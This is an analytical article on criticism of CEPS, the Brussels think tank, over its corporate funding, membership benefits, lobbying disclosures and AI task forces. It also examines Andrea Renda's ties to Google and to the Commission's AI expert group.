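# Criticism of CEPS's corporate funding and paid task forces in digital policy

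## How CEPS is funded and who its critics are

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels. According to its website, it was founded in 1983, is a non-profit association under Belgian law, and works on most areas of European Union policy, from banking and migration to energy and artificial intelligence. Companies pay it membership fees, and many also pay to join its discussions of particular policy questions. CEPS also does research for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts the laws those companies must obey. Since 2005, campaigners against corporate lobbying have asked whether CEPS can be independent of the companies that pay it. The question became more pressing when large technology companies joined its work on AI while its researchers advised the Commission on AI rules. CEPS replies that it has many funders, limits how much each may give,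 and forbids them all to dictate results.

In 2025 CEPS had 81 staff and 160 members, released 201 publications and held 105 events, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The publications ranged from short opinion pieces, of which there were 72, to long studies, some written under contract for EU institutions. In *Think tanks in Brussels*, a survey for the French government's planning commission, Blum (2026) writes that CEPS mainly wants to reach the European Commission. CEPS researchers also presented studies to several European Parliament committees in 2025.

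### Income by source

CEPS publishes its income as percentages, without a total in euros. Blum put its funding for 2024 at EUR 6.2 million. The accounts that CEPS filed with the National Bank of Belgium show operating income of EUR 7,612,978 for the same year, according to GiveRadar's *Centre for European Policy Studies*, an entry in a commercial database of charities. Neither source explains the difference. One possible cause is that the filed accounts include money earmarked for CEPS's project partners, which CEPS leaves out of its own breakdown.

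The table applies CEPS's 2025 percentages to those two totals, so the euro amounts are estimates, reliable only as orders of magnitude.

| Source of income | Share of net income, 2025 | Rough value, EUR million |
|---|---|---|
| Commission research grants | 27.4% | 1.7–2.1 |
| Foundation grants | 16.2% | 1.0–1.2 |
| Membership fees | 13.5% | 0.8–1.0 |
| Projects for private organisations | 11.7% | 0.7–0.9 |
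| Commission tenders | 8.4% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Event sponsorship and fees | 6.9% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Tenders from other EU institutions | 5.2% | 0.3–0.4 |
| European Parliament framework contracts | 4.8% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Projects for national governments | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| Projects for international institutions | 2.9% | 0.2 |

EU institutions are CEPS's largest source of funding by a wide margin. The four EU lines in its funding chart add up to 45.8%, although the text beside the chart gives "just over 40%". Projects for private organisations account for 10% in the text and 11.7% in the chart. That share has hardly changed since 2021, when it was 10.8%. CEPS's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) included a plan to keep assignments with a single private sponsor "to a strict minimum".

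CEPS's 2025 funding chart has no separate line for task forces. In CEPS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the management thanks the private sector for supporting "our task forces and special research projects", but the chart doesn't show whether CEPS records this money under private projects, event fees or another line. The total that companies pay CEPS therefore can't be calculated, but an upper limit can be estimated. Business would account for 32% of total funding if task force fees fell under membership fees, private projects or event income, where they would naturally belong, and if companies supplied all the money in those three lines. The real share must be lower, because embassies, regional governments and universities also pay membership fees.

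The financial overview also does not link any sum to a specific payer. CEPS publishes its members' names, but not their class of membership or what else they paid for. The overview and member list together show that Google is a member, but not whether it also sponsored an event or commissioned a study. Other Brussels think tanks publish more. Blum cites Bruegel, which specialises in economics, as one that discloses each donor's name and the amount given. The European Policy Centre (EPC), a close competitor of CEPS, gives its exact total income (EUR 5,822,087 for 2025) in EPC's *Financing*.

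Much of CEPS's defence rests on a cap on corporate funding. Its *Independence of research* states that no single corporate donor accounts for more than 2.5% of its annual income. On the two totals above, that is between EUR 155,000 and EUR 190,000 a year, or five to six times the highest membership fee. The cap would therefore matter only for a company that also paid for projects, events or task forces, and CEPS does not specify whether it counts those payments towards the limit. The cap also applies to each company separately, so six technology companies could together supply up to 15% of CEPS's income without any of them exceeding it. Still, CEPS does have many funders. Blum ranks it third among some twenty Brussels think tanks for diversity of funding, behind Bruegel and the European Policy Centre. That ranking is rough, since it includes only 42 funders for CEPS, while CEPS counts 160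 members.

### What company membership buys

The price list in CEPS's *Corporate membership* has two classes for 2026, both priced before VAT.

| Benefit | Corporate member, EUR 15,000 | Premium corporate member, EUR 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefings from the chief executive or senior researchers | Two a year | Four a year |
| Task forces | Half price | Free |
| Ideas Lab, CEPS's main annual conference | Five invitations | Ten invitations and one speaker |
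| High-level public events | Priority access | Priority access and reserved seats |
| Event organised jointly with CEPS | 30% discount | One a year at no cost |

Members in both classes may attend closed roundtables with CEPS experts and an annual dinner with the chief executive. They also answer a yearly survey on CEPS's research priorities and its membership programme. Business associations pay a lower fee of EUR 10,000. Civil society organisations pay EUR 500 and get a quarter off the price of a task force.

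A task force is a series of closed meetings on one policy question, and most participants pay to join. A CEPS researcher, the rapporteur, runs the meetings and writes a final report with recommendations for policymakers. CEPS finished three task forces in 2025, on quantum-safe encryption, retail payments and the EU's overseas investment programme.

Members in the two classes mostly pay for time with CEPS's own staff, but CEPS also advertises contact with officials. Its general recruitment page, *Membership*, promises the chance "to interact directly with EU decision-makers", formally and informally. The page also offers commissioned research "on a topic of joint interest" and describes members as sounding boards for testing whether CEPS's recommendations are feasible. Critics who argue that companies pay for access can cite CEPS's own list of membership benefits.

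Under CEPS's independence rules, members may take part in its activities but cannot determine the outcome of research, the agenda of a meeting or a recommendation. Research contracts may not fix findings in advance, and management must tell the board about sponsored work that could look like a conflict of interest. The rules still leave room for softer influence, such as a company's answers to the survey on research priorities. CEPS does not explain on its price list or in its rules how it uses those answers.

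The latest CEPS member list, for 2025, has 53 names under the corporate heading. The large technology companies among them are Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The corporate list also includes Deutsche Telekom, Hitachi, Siemens, banks, oil companies and a few public bodies such as the European Investment Bank. It includes several public-affairs consultancies, among them Edelman, FleishmanHillard and FTI Consulting, but not their clients. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, is on the separate list of institutional members.

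### The EU Transparency Register

One place to look for the missing sums is the EU Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations that seek to influence EU policy declare their interests and finances. In May 2026 it listed 17,269 organisations, of which 47% were companies or business associations and 27% were non-governmental organisations, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). About 700 are think tanks, according to Blum.

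The register began as a voluntary scheme. The European Policy Centre (EPC) joined in January 2009 and describes itself in *Transparency* as the first major Brussels think tank on EU affairs to do so. At the time, the Commission's definition covered anyone whose activities aimed to influence EU policy and decisions. No law requires think tanks to register, but under a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, they must do so for certain kinds of contact, including meetings with commissioners and their most senior officials.

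The reform also changed what think tanks declare. LobbyFacts' *Bruegel* records that since 20 September 2021, organisations that class themselves as non-commercial no longer have to estimate their lobbying spending, as companies still must. Under the 2021 agreement, they instead declare their total budget and main types of funding, and name a contributor only if it supplied more than 10% of the budget and more than EUR 10,000. A company within CEPS's 2.5% cap falls far below the 10% threshold, so CEPS can comply fully with the register without disclosing how much any corporate member contributes.

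Before the change, CEPS reported lobbying costs of EUR 1,125,000 for 2017, according to LobbyFacts' *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)*, and between EUR 800,000 and EUR 899,999 for 2019, according to LobbyFacts' page on its later registration. LobbyFacts warns that the 2019 figure is so high that CEPS may have over-declared. This is plausible because a think tank has to decide for itself how much of its research and how many of its conferences count as attempts to influence policy, and that decision could change the total by hundreds of thousands of euros. The figures were a poor measure of lobbying, but nothing better replaced them when the reporting ended.

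### The campaigners and their own money

Two of CEPS's critics, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run LobbyFacts together. Corporate Europe Observatory calls it "our online database" in *The EU's lobby league table*. The figures come from the registrants' own declarations, so readers can check them without trusting the two groups, but LobbyFacts adds its own warnings beside them.

The Observatory is a Brussels research and campaign group that does not claim to be neutral. Its stated purpose, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are*, is to "expose and challenge" the privileged access that corporations and their lobby groups enjoy in EU policymaking. It refuses money from companies and EU institutions, and is funded by individual donations and foundation grants. In 2024 its funders included the Adessium Foundation (EUR 149,000), the Open Society Initiative for Europe (EUR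 129,570) and the Isvara Foundation (EUR 100,000). Some funders have their own aims in digital policy. Reset, for example, which gave EUR 70,167, wants stricter rules for large technology companies.

The Observatory discloses more about its funding than CEPS does, but depends on fewer funders. It publishes the name and amount of each foundation grant. Adessium's grant alone equals about 15% of the Observatory's stated total of secured grants, EUR 980,178, which is labeled 2023 but appears beneath a table for 2024. No company could provide that large a share of CEPS's funding under its 2.5% cap.

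LobbyControl, which often publishes with the Observatory, is a German association that monitors lobbying and campaigns for tighter rules on it. It relies mainly on donations and subscriptions from supporters. Both groups want less corporate influence in Brussels, which is a reason to look at the documents behind their claims about CEPS but not to dismiss the claims.

Others have written about technology companies' funding of think tanks generally. The investigative outlet Follow the Money reported in October 2025 that at least EUR 115 million of some EUR 350 million in think tank funding came from American sources, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta had spent more than EUR 7 million on leading think tanks in 2023. The Good Lobby, another transparency group, gives these figures in its summary, *What if US interest drives Brussels' most influential think tanks* (2025), which does not mention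 CEPS. Blum cautions that much of the American total went to American institutes with an office or an interest in Brussels. In his narrower sample of 21 organisations, he found about EUR 4 million a year from American funders. Google was the largest private donor, at around EUR 1 million, but he does not say how much it paid CEPS.

*The EU's Propaganda Machine*, published by MCC Brussels, criticises CEPS from the opposite direction, describing it as a recipient of EU project money that consistently argues for more European integration. MCC Brussels is a Eurosceptic think tank and, by Blum's account, gets its whole budget from a body close to the Hungarian government, so it is hardly a more neutral judge than the Observatory. Yet the case against EU funding rests on the same reasoning as the case against corporate funding, and it applies to a larger share of CEPS's income. Blum himself thinks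 EU money may help explain why Brussels think tanks lean pro-European, but he stresses that any such effect is indirect.

### Disclosure, access and influence

The critics and CEPS often talk past each other because they run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Does CEPS disclose its funding? Here the test is whether an outsider can find out who paid, how much and for what.

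Price lists, participant lists and records of meetings can show whether the funding buys access, regardless of what CEPS later writes. Full disclosure would not reduce any such access.

The most serious charge against CEPS, and by far the hardest to prove, is that its funding changes its conclusions. Proving it would take evidence that drafts changed after a funder objected, or that CEPS's conclusions match its funders' interests more closely than the conclusions of comparable researchers without such funding do. A single report proves little either way. In 2025, when six of the largest technology companies were among its members, CEPS promoted a study it had written with two German foundations and University College London on "EuroStack", a plan to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. CEPS would be unlikely to do that if it simply followed its American members' wishes, but the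 study cannot show whether a task force that included those companies would have reached the same conclusions.

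## First criticism of corporate membership, 2005 to 2016

### The 2005 survey

In March 2005 Siim Kallas, a European commissioner, announced a plan to make lobbying in Brussels more open. That summer Corporate Europe Observatory asked 15 think tanks for their sources of income in the last financial year and a list of their current funders. It sent the questions by fax and email and followed up by phone. After two weeks only the Institut Hayek, a small free-market group, had replied. Corporate Europe Observatory published the results in July as *Transparency unthinkable?* (2005).

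The answers that came after reminders varied. The European Policy Centre stated its 2004 budget down to the euro, and Friends of Europe, another large Brussels think tank, broke its income down by type of payer. The International Policy Network refused outright. The Stockholm Network sent several emails without naming a single funder, and the Lisbon Council promised to phone back but didn't. Bruegel was not in the sample. Its website already listed its corporate members and the EUR 50,000 each paid.

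CEPS was moderately transparent about its funding. A spokesperson told the Observatory that CEPS did not disclose exact amounts but was usually very open about who its funders were. Most of its income came from Commission grants and company membership fees. Companies in the top membership class, the Inner Circle, paid EUR 30,000 a year, which is still the top fee in 2026. The Observatory could name BP, Credit Suisse and Société Générale de Belgique as Inner Circle members, so at the time an outsider could apparently work out what BP paid for membership.

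The spokesperson argued that, with about 115 companies paying, "not one of them can claim ownership over us". The Observatory acknowledged that CEPS did not seem to accept earmarked money from companies or let them sponsor events and publications. It contrasted this with the New Defence Agenda, a defence policy forum that offered companies a "tailor-made" discussion paper for EUR 30,000 and sponsorship of a press dinner for EUR 6,000. In 2005, CEPS's critics doubted that a think tank living on fees from multinationals would recommend policies those companies found unacceptable, but they did not accuse it of selling particular pieces of work.

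Corporate Europe Observatory's *Brussels think tanks persist in funding secrecy* (2006), a follow-up survey of 20 think tanks, gave figures for that dependence. CEPS's website at the time put its 2005 income at EUR 5.9 million, with 39% from membership fees, "essentially corporate sponsorships", and another 14% from the private sector. Together these made up about EUR 3.1 million, just over half the total. The first survey had called CEPS "overwhelmingly dependent" on corporate membership fees, which is too strong for 39%, but business did supply a very large part of the budget.

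The Observatory also asked 22 large companies with lobbying offices in Brussels what they gave to think tanks. Only BASF and DuPont gave clear answers. Eight companies did not reply, five refused, and the others sent partial answers or said they did not support any think tank focused on the EU. The replies therefore revealed little of what CEPS would not disclose.

Some think tanks were also concerned about corporate funding. In October 2005 the European Policy Institutes Network, which CEPS lists on LobbyFacts among the networks it coordinates, held a meeting on transparency. Participants agreed that funding was the key issue and named "the growing share of funding by large corporations" as a particular concern.

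The Commission opened its public register of lobbyists in 2008 and expected think tanks to join. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Will think tanks get away with boycotting the register?* reported that Staffan Jerneck, then CEPS's director, told a gathering of lobbyists he had "never thought" about joining. Yet Jerneck and three colleagues had been on the European Parliament's list of accredited lobbyists in July 2005. The Observatory acknowledged in the same piece that CEPS and other large think tanks by then published much of their funding information. CEPS registered in September 2011.

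### The 2016 study

In July 2016 Corporate Europe Observatory published *Thinking allowed?*, a study of 19 organisations. It criticised CEPS's disclosure less than before, and credited CEPS with clear web pages on who its members were and what membership entailed. Its complaint was about what the members got for their money.

In 2016, CEPS drew 45% of its income from the Commission and about 18% from membership fees, which ran from EUR 6,000 to EUR 18,000 for ordinary corporate members. The members' share had fallen by more than half since 2005. Accounting is unlikely to explain the drop, because CEPS left money earmarked for its project partners out of the 2016 total, which makes the members' share look bigger.

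CEPS also had more recorded encounters with senior Commission officials than any other think tank, with at least 20 between December 2014 and March 2016. A footnote in the study gives the number as 24, probably because the database the Observatory used can list a meeting more than once when several officials attend. At least two of the 20 were public events at which an official spoke.

The study describes how companies could benefit from such contacts. CEPS held events in cooperation with Telefónica and Shell. It also organised a lunch with the European Services Forum, a group lobbying for the EU-US trade deal then under negotiation, where one of the Commission's negotiators spoke. These joint events seem slightly at odds with the 2005 concession about sponsorship, although the Observatory does not report whether Telefónica or Shell paid for theirs. The two sides largely agreed on the facts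 about access. CEPS confirmed that it brought officials and company representatives together to debate, and saw nothing wrong with it.

### The dispute over lobbying costs

In the Transparency Register, CEPS had declared lobbying costs of less than EUR 9,999, along with 50 full-time equivalent lobbyists and four employees with European Parliament passes. The Observatory questioned how the declared costs could be consistent with those staff numbers.

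CEPS replied by email that it had met Commission officials either to interview them for its research or to discuss its findings in public debates. It also organised meetings where officials, companies and others debated. CEPS did not consider any of this lobbying, because lobbying implies "putting forward a specific interest". It said a think tank's role was to offer constructive and well-argued new ideas, which policymakers might or might not take up, since CEPS was one of several think tanks in Brussels. It did have an external relations team that helped researchers promote their work and dealt with the Parliament and the Commission, and it said this was why it held the passes and had ticked the lowest box. CEPS said it would have ticked a box for EUR 0 if there had been one, since it paid none of its fifty-odd employees to lobby directly or indirectly.

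This reply does not fit the Register's definition, which covered all activities "designed to influence - directly or indirectly - policymaking" and decisions in the EU institutions. The definition did not require the influence to serve a specific interest; CEPS added that condition. CEPS said its proposals were meant to stimulate effective policymaking, and it had staff promoting them to policymakers, which is indirect influence on any natural reading. The Register covered more than lobbying in the everyday sense, which CEPS could fairly argue it did not do. The Observatory itself had written in 2005 that think tanks generally did little lobbying in the strict sense. The entry was also inconsistent, because if 50 people worked on activities that the Register covered, their salaries came to far more than EUR 9,999.

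The record of meetings supports part of CEPS's account. LobbyFacts lists 23 meetings between December 2014 and the end of March 2016. Two of them, on 24 November 2015, look like research interviews, as they were about the working of the Commission's group on external action, the subject of a policy brief that CEPS was preparing. Others are harder to classify, because the listed subjects don't show whether CEPS went to ask questions or to argue for something. In July 2015 CEPS met a member of commissioner Günther Oettinger's private office about "copyright, geoblocking". In February 2016 it attended a meeting with the energy commissioner on market design, together with Greenpeace and a long list of industry associations.

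Other think tanks struggled with the same form. Nine of the 16 in the Observatory's sample that were registered as think tanks in March 2016 declared lobbying costs of less than EUR 9,999. Friends of Europe, one of the nine, replied that almost its whole budget would count as lobbying under a broad reading, and that it had asked the Commission to separate direct lobbying from work that had an indirect influence. The European Policy Centre declared lobbying costs for 2014 higher than its total budget.

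The definition was hard to apply, but two of CEPS's peers applied it. Bruegel had also declared less than EUR 9,999. After the Observatory pointed out the words "directly or indirectly", Bruegel raised its figure to between EUR 3,750,000 and EUR 3,999,999. The Centre for European Reform, a London think tank, went from the same low band to between EUR 1,250,000 and EUR 1,499,999 in March 2016. Bruegel explained in a later entry, kept by LobbyFacts, that it cannot separate the time it spends on EU institutions from the time it spends on national governments, so it counts all its costs and staff. Such a figure measures little more than the size of the organisation, but it follows the rule.

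CEPS later changed its entry too. For 2017 it declared EUR 1,125,000, more than a hundred times the old ceiling, but only one lobbyist, down from 50. A single lobbyist does not cost that much, so CEPS must have included other spending, perhaps on publications and events, without counting the people who did the work. For 2019, under a new registration, it declared 12 people making up 3.75 full-time posts, according to LobbyFacts. CEPS gave no reason for the change in its 2017 entry, but that entry denied only the "direct representation of interests", while its email to the Observatory had also denied indirect lobbying.

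The Register put little pressure on organisations to declare accurate figures. It was still voluntary at the end of 2016, as Dionigi and Martens (2016) point out in *The EU Transparency Register*. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyPlanet Brüssel*, a guide with data from June 2017, nobody systematically checked the figures that organisations declared.

### How Transparify rated CEPS

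Transparify, a project based in Tbilisi and funded by the Open Society Foundations, provides a less partisan measure of disclosure. It awarded think tanks up to five stars for how much they disclosed about their funders on their websites. CEPS received three stars in *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015?* (2015), the same as the year before, and three again in *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2016?* (2016). Bruegel received five in both reports, while the Centre for European Reform rose from two to three.

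The three stars CEPS received in 2016 usually meant that a think tank listed all or most donors in two or three broad bands by amount. Of the 27 organisations in that year's table for the EU excluding Britain, 12 scored higher than CEPS and 11 lower. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them?* (2014) had classed all think tanks with three stars or fewer as lacking transparency. A fourth star required at least four precise bands covering every donor above USD 5,000. CEPS already charged its corporate members by category, so publishing the list of members with their fees would have met much of this requirement. *5 star*, Transparify's list of top-rated think tanks for 2018, includes Bruegel but not CEPS.

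Transparify saw nothing wrong with think tanks taking money from companies or anyone else, provided they disclosed it. The Observatory disagreed. *Thinking allowed?* praised Bruegel's openness but added that "transparency should not be confused with independence", pointing out that Bruegel's corporate members could help set its research agenda. A five-star rating therefore could not have resolved the Observatory's main objection to CEPS.

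### Do many funders protect independence?

CEPS had answered that objection in 2005, when its spokesperson said that no single company among so many could own it. Bruegel made the same argument that year, stating on its website that no member supplied more than 7% of its revenue and that spreading its funding this way was a key requirement for its independence.

The argument is good against pressure from any one company. An Inner Circle fee of EUR 30,000 was about 0.5% of CEPS's income in 2005, so CEPS could have lost it without much difficulty. ExxonMobil's membership is consistent with the argument. The company was a corporate member of CEPS in 2006, when it was also financing groups that fought the EU's climate policies, but the Observatory conceded that CEPS was not known as particularly hostile to action on climate change.

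The argument that CEPS can afford to lose any one funder is weaker when that funder pays it through many channels. In January 2010 a CEPS spokesman, Marco Incerti, made this argument about the Commission. He told European Business Review that the Commission's grant of EUR 140,000 was 2% of CEPS's budget, so "we could afford to lose it" (*EU-funded think tanks defend their credibility*, 2010). But he also acknowledged that EU institutions signed off on about a third of CEPS's income once all its EU projects were included, a share CEPS could hardly have afforded to lose.

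Friends of Europe had defended itself by saying that most of its members had competing or conflicting interests. The Observatory replied in 2016 that companies compete in the market but often have closely aligned interests on policy, which is why they form business associations. This argument also applies to CEPS, though the Observatory did not direct it there. The number of members with a stake in a given question matters more than the total number. In 2016 CEPS's members included more than a dozen banks and other financial firms, which would probably have taken similar positions on a new rule for banks. On other questions the members would have split. For example, a power company like Vattenfall and an oil company like ExxonMobil might want different climate policies.

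How much influence members could have through a shared preference also depends on how much income CEPS would lose if they left together. Membership fees fell from 39% of CEPS's income in 2005 to about 18% in 2016, so a threat to leave together, which nobody has reported, would have been much less effective by the time the Observatory spelled out the argument. Even without a threat, researchers may avoid conclusions that they expect most members to dislike.

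The Observatory's only example of CEPS's work reflecting its members' interests was carbon trading. It called CEPS, through its Carbon Market Forum, one of the architects of the EU's push for carbon markets, which it described as heavily driven by corporations. But many economists with no company funding favour a carbon price, so CEPS could have reached the same view without its members' influence. Neither the 2005 survey nor the 2016 study compared CEPS's recommendations with those of researchers without company funding.

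## Technology companies, AI task forces and advice to the Commission, 2018 to 2023

Up to 2016, critics mostly objected to CEPS's corporate membership as a whole. From 2018 they focused on artificial intelligence, because technology companies were paying to join CEPS's discussions of AI while one of its researchers advised the Commission on the subject. This criticism is easier to check than the earlier criticism because CEPS published the prices, participants and recommendations.

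### The 2018 task force on AI

CEPS started its first task force on AI in June 2018. According to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the task force aimed to bring the debate back from extreme cases, such as the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, to practical questions of liability, transparency and data policy. Andrea Renda, a CEPS senior research fellow who headed its work on regulation and the digital economy, chaired the task force and wrote its report.

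CEPS charged its corporate members EUR 1,500 to take part and other companies EUR 5,000, with a possible discount for those that joined CEPS. Small firms and industry associations paid EUR 500, and NGOs, trade unions and academics paid EUR 300. The speakers announced for the second meeting included Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. The final list of guest speakers includes Viola's assistant but not Viola, who may have sent the assistant instead.

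Renda (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the task force's final report, lists 39 members besides himself. They came from these organisations:

| Type | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Technology and telecoms | CA Technologies, Deutsche Telekom, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, SAP, Spotify, Telefónica |
| Finance and data | BBVA, London Stock Exchange Group, RELX, Schufa, Zurich Insurance |
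| Consultancies | Accenture, Afore Consulting, Deloitte, FTI Consulting, TrustEUAffairs |
| Business associations and similar | Assonime, Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, Information Technology Industry Council, Luxembourg House of Financial Technology |
| Public bodies and research | European Parliament, the Commission's Joint Research Centre, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, the German think tank SWP |

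The remaining member had served in the European Parliament. In all, 33 of the 39 members came from the business side. Half of the 26 guest speakers were researchers, so the companies also heard from people outside business. But no NGO or trade union appears among the members or speakers, although Renda wrote in his introduction that civil society representatives had presented their views. The price of EUR 300 is unlikely to have kept them away.

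If each of the 20 companies in the table paid the listed price once, the task force earned CEPS roughly EUR 30,000 to EUR 100,000. That is a small part of CEPS's annual income of several million euros. Readers of the report might still want to know about the fees, but neither the front matter nor the list of members mentions them.

A disclaimer in the front matter says the views are those of Renda, "writing in a personal capacity", and not necessarily those of CEPS or the members. But Renda presented many recommendations as the task force's own, with phrases such as "the CEPS Task Force supports". A reader can't tell from this which recommendations the companies backed, or whether any of them objected.

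CEPS used the same format in September 2019 for a task force on AI and cybersecurity, led by Lorenzo Pupillo. Its membership was more mixed, with seventeen private organisations, eight EU institutions, two international bodies, five universities and think tanks, and two civil society organisations, according to the summary reposted in CISO2CISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. One of the four people on its scientific board worked for IBM, according to CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. After the final report came out in May 2021, one participant, the security company Vectra, called itself "a key contributor" in *New think tank report shapes EU thinking on AI and cybersecurity*. That is marketing, but it suggests what companies hope to get from a task force.

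### The recommendations and the companies' positions

In 2018 the Commission set up a high-level expert group on AI to advise it, and the group published draft ethics guidelines that December. Renda's 2019 report contains 44 recommendations, about half on those draft guidelines and the rest on future EU policy and investment.

Several of the task force's most important recommendations suited the companies that took part. The task force did not find "sufficient grounds" for public certification or mandatory standards for AI. It preferred to promote the ethics guidelines through "monitored self-regulation", under which the Commission would first watch the market and consider further measures only if services seemed unlikely to comply. It saw no strong evidence for a massive revision of existing law on product liability and machinery, and it advised against stricter rules on access to data.

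These positions resemble what large technology companies later asked for. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the Observatory, Schyns (2023) writes that the companies lobbied the Commission during the drafting of the AI Act to let providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Self-assessment under a law is stricter than self-regulation with no law, but both leave much of the checking to the company.

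Renda argued for caution because standards set too early can lock an industry into an inferior technical path, a familiar argument in the economics of technology. He also wrote that the market was already producing its own certification schemes, and named SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Telefónica and IBM as companies signalling their willingness to go beyond existing ethical principles. All five had staff in the task force, which he did not mention in that passage. They may have been the best-known examples, but readers would weigh the praise differently if they knew the companies were paying participants.

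Other recommendations were less convenient for the members. The task force wanted the guidelines to list prohibited uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons and the full delegation of certain life-or-death decisions. It also wanted the most ambitious ethical principles to be compulsory for AI bought by public administrations. On liability, it favoured "relative strict liability", especially when a business sells to consumers. Under this rule, an injured person would not have to prove that the supplier was at fault. Renda also considered the existing legal framework largely adequate, so the proposal was less radical than it sounds.

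Another contrast concerns the makers of general-purpose AI, systems that other companies can adapt to many uses. Schyns reports that in 2022 Google wanted the duty to comply with the AI Act to fall on the companies that adapt such a system to a high-risk task, not on the company that built it. Microsoft saw no need for a specific section on general-purpose AI. Three years earlier Renda had thought it too early to predict how the market would develop. He raised the possibility that technology firms and consultancies would supply small businesses with most of their AI as ready-trained algorithms, in which case the suppliers, not the small businesses, would align the algorithms with ethical principles. He offered this as a reason why mandatory standards might be unnecessary, a conclusion Google could have welcomed even if it disliked the idea of leaving that work to suppliers.

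In April 2021 the Commission proposed binding rules that went further than the task force had advised. If the companies had joined the task force to prevent such rules, they did not succeed. The proposal would require assessments of high-risk systems, by one estimate 10 to 15% of all AI, and ban social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. Renda's report had described social scoring as a "problematic" or "borderline" use that might be suitable for pilot tests.

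The report was therefore closest to its members' views on the main question of 2019, whether to regulate AI at all beyond existing law. This could be because the members influenced the report, as critics charge, but it could also be because the chair already distrusted early regulation. A better test would be to compare the report with one from a similar group that had more NGOs and no paying companies.

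### Andrea Renda's overlapping roles

Between 2017 and 2021 Renda held several posts that connected him to technology companies, to the Commission or to both.

| Period | Role | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Senior research fellow at CEPS | Google, Facebook and Microsoft were corporate members |
| 2017 to 2020 | Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institution | Google funded the chair |
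| From 2018 | Member of the high-level expert group on AI | The Commission appointed the group; Google and IBM also had seats |
| 2018 to February 2019 | Chair and rapporteur of the CEPS task force on AI | Companies paid to take part |
| By 2021 | Leader of CEPS's study on the costs of AI regulation | CEPS did the study for the Commission |

The most important overlap for the question of access is that companies paid to join a task force whose chair sat on the Commission's expert group, and the task force then proposed changes to that group's draft guidelines. Google and IBM gained little because they had seats on the expert group and could propose changes directly. Companies without a seat, such as Facebook and Microsoft, had more to gain.

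Criticism of Renda's links to Google predates the task force. In March 2018 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, wrote in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe* that Google began funding CEPS in 2014, while the Commission was investigating the company for abusing its market power. CEPS scholars then published a series of papers opposing the investigations. At a European Parliament forum in January 2015 on whether internet monopolies would rule the economy, Renda opened by asking, "What Internet monopolies?"

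A month later, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Chair's Inaugural Lecture Discusses a Google Priority* added that none of Renda's papers had disclosed Google's support for CEPS. This is the stronger part of the group's case. The group also accused him of echoing Google's scepticism about strict liability for self-driving cars, but the quotation it printed shows him setting out one side of a debate and then saying "we don't have answers for this". The next year he recommended a form of strict liability.

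### The EUobserver investigation

*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, published by the Brussels news site EUobserver in April 2022, counted 26 business representatives in the expert group, along with 21 academics, six people from civil society and three public agencies. At least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. EUobserver gave the most space to Renda and Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher whose research centre received money from Google and Microsoft. Floridi had also been a guest speaker at the CEPS task force.

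EUobserver offered weak evidence about the content of CEPS's work. It quoted the task force's report on "the enormous promise" of AI despite "challenges", but almost anyone writing about AI in 2019 could have said the same. It did not compare the report's recommendations with what the companies wanted.

Renda replied that his posts had not interfered with his work on the expert group, where he was an independent member. He said he had "successfully applied" for the chair at the College of Europe, and that Google had played no part in choosing him and had never meddled in his work. He told EUobserver that, as an academic, he did not side with "any private or public power".

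Nothing in the investigation contradicts this account. But Renda was responding to the accusation that Google gave him instructions, and a person can have a conflict of interest without receiving instructions. Experts appointed in a personal capacity had to act independently and have no conflicts of interest. It was up to the Commission to judge whether a chair that Google paid for was a conflict, and outsiders can't tell whether it ever did. When EUobserver asked for the experts' declarations of independence, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data.

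Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying strategies of technology and tobacco companies, said that money does not necessarily change a person's views, but that there is "self-selection". Academics who are critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies fund. The views of those who do apply therefore become more common in universities and policymaking than they otherwise would be, even if the applicants are sincere and free from interference.

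On this argument, Renda's reply could be completely true and the critics could still have a point. The argument also suggests another reading of the Tech Transparency Project's chronology, in which Google joined CEPS in 2014 partly because researchers there already doubted the case against the company. Deciding between the two readings would require comparing CEPS's papers on competition policy from before and after 2014, which the group did not do.

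Self-selection is a claim about a whole field, so a single career can't confirm or refute it. The expert group included a counterexample in Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also took money from technology companies. It criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for regulation and "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would forbid outright. Thomas Metzinger, the German philosopher who led the group's work on red lines, told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the text. The CEPS task force had at least recommended some prohibitions, despite its corporate members.

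### Undeclared ties to think tanks

While the expert group was finishing its work, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory were examining whether technology companies declared their ties to think tanks. The EU Transparency Register requires companies to list the organisations they belong to. *Big Tech Lobbying*, which the two groups published in September 2020, reported that Facebook, Apple and Google had left memberships out of their entries, and that Facebook had omitted several. Amazon declared its link to the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), another Brussels think tank, only after LobbyControl complained to the Register's secretariat.

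The campaign had some effect. *The Lobby Network*, a joint study by the two groups (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), reports that Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook had all updated their entries by August 2021. Google alone had ties to 19 think tanks. The study still describes the disclosures as incomplete, because Amazon supported a think tank that it had not declared.

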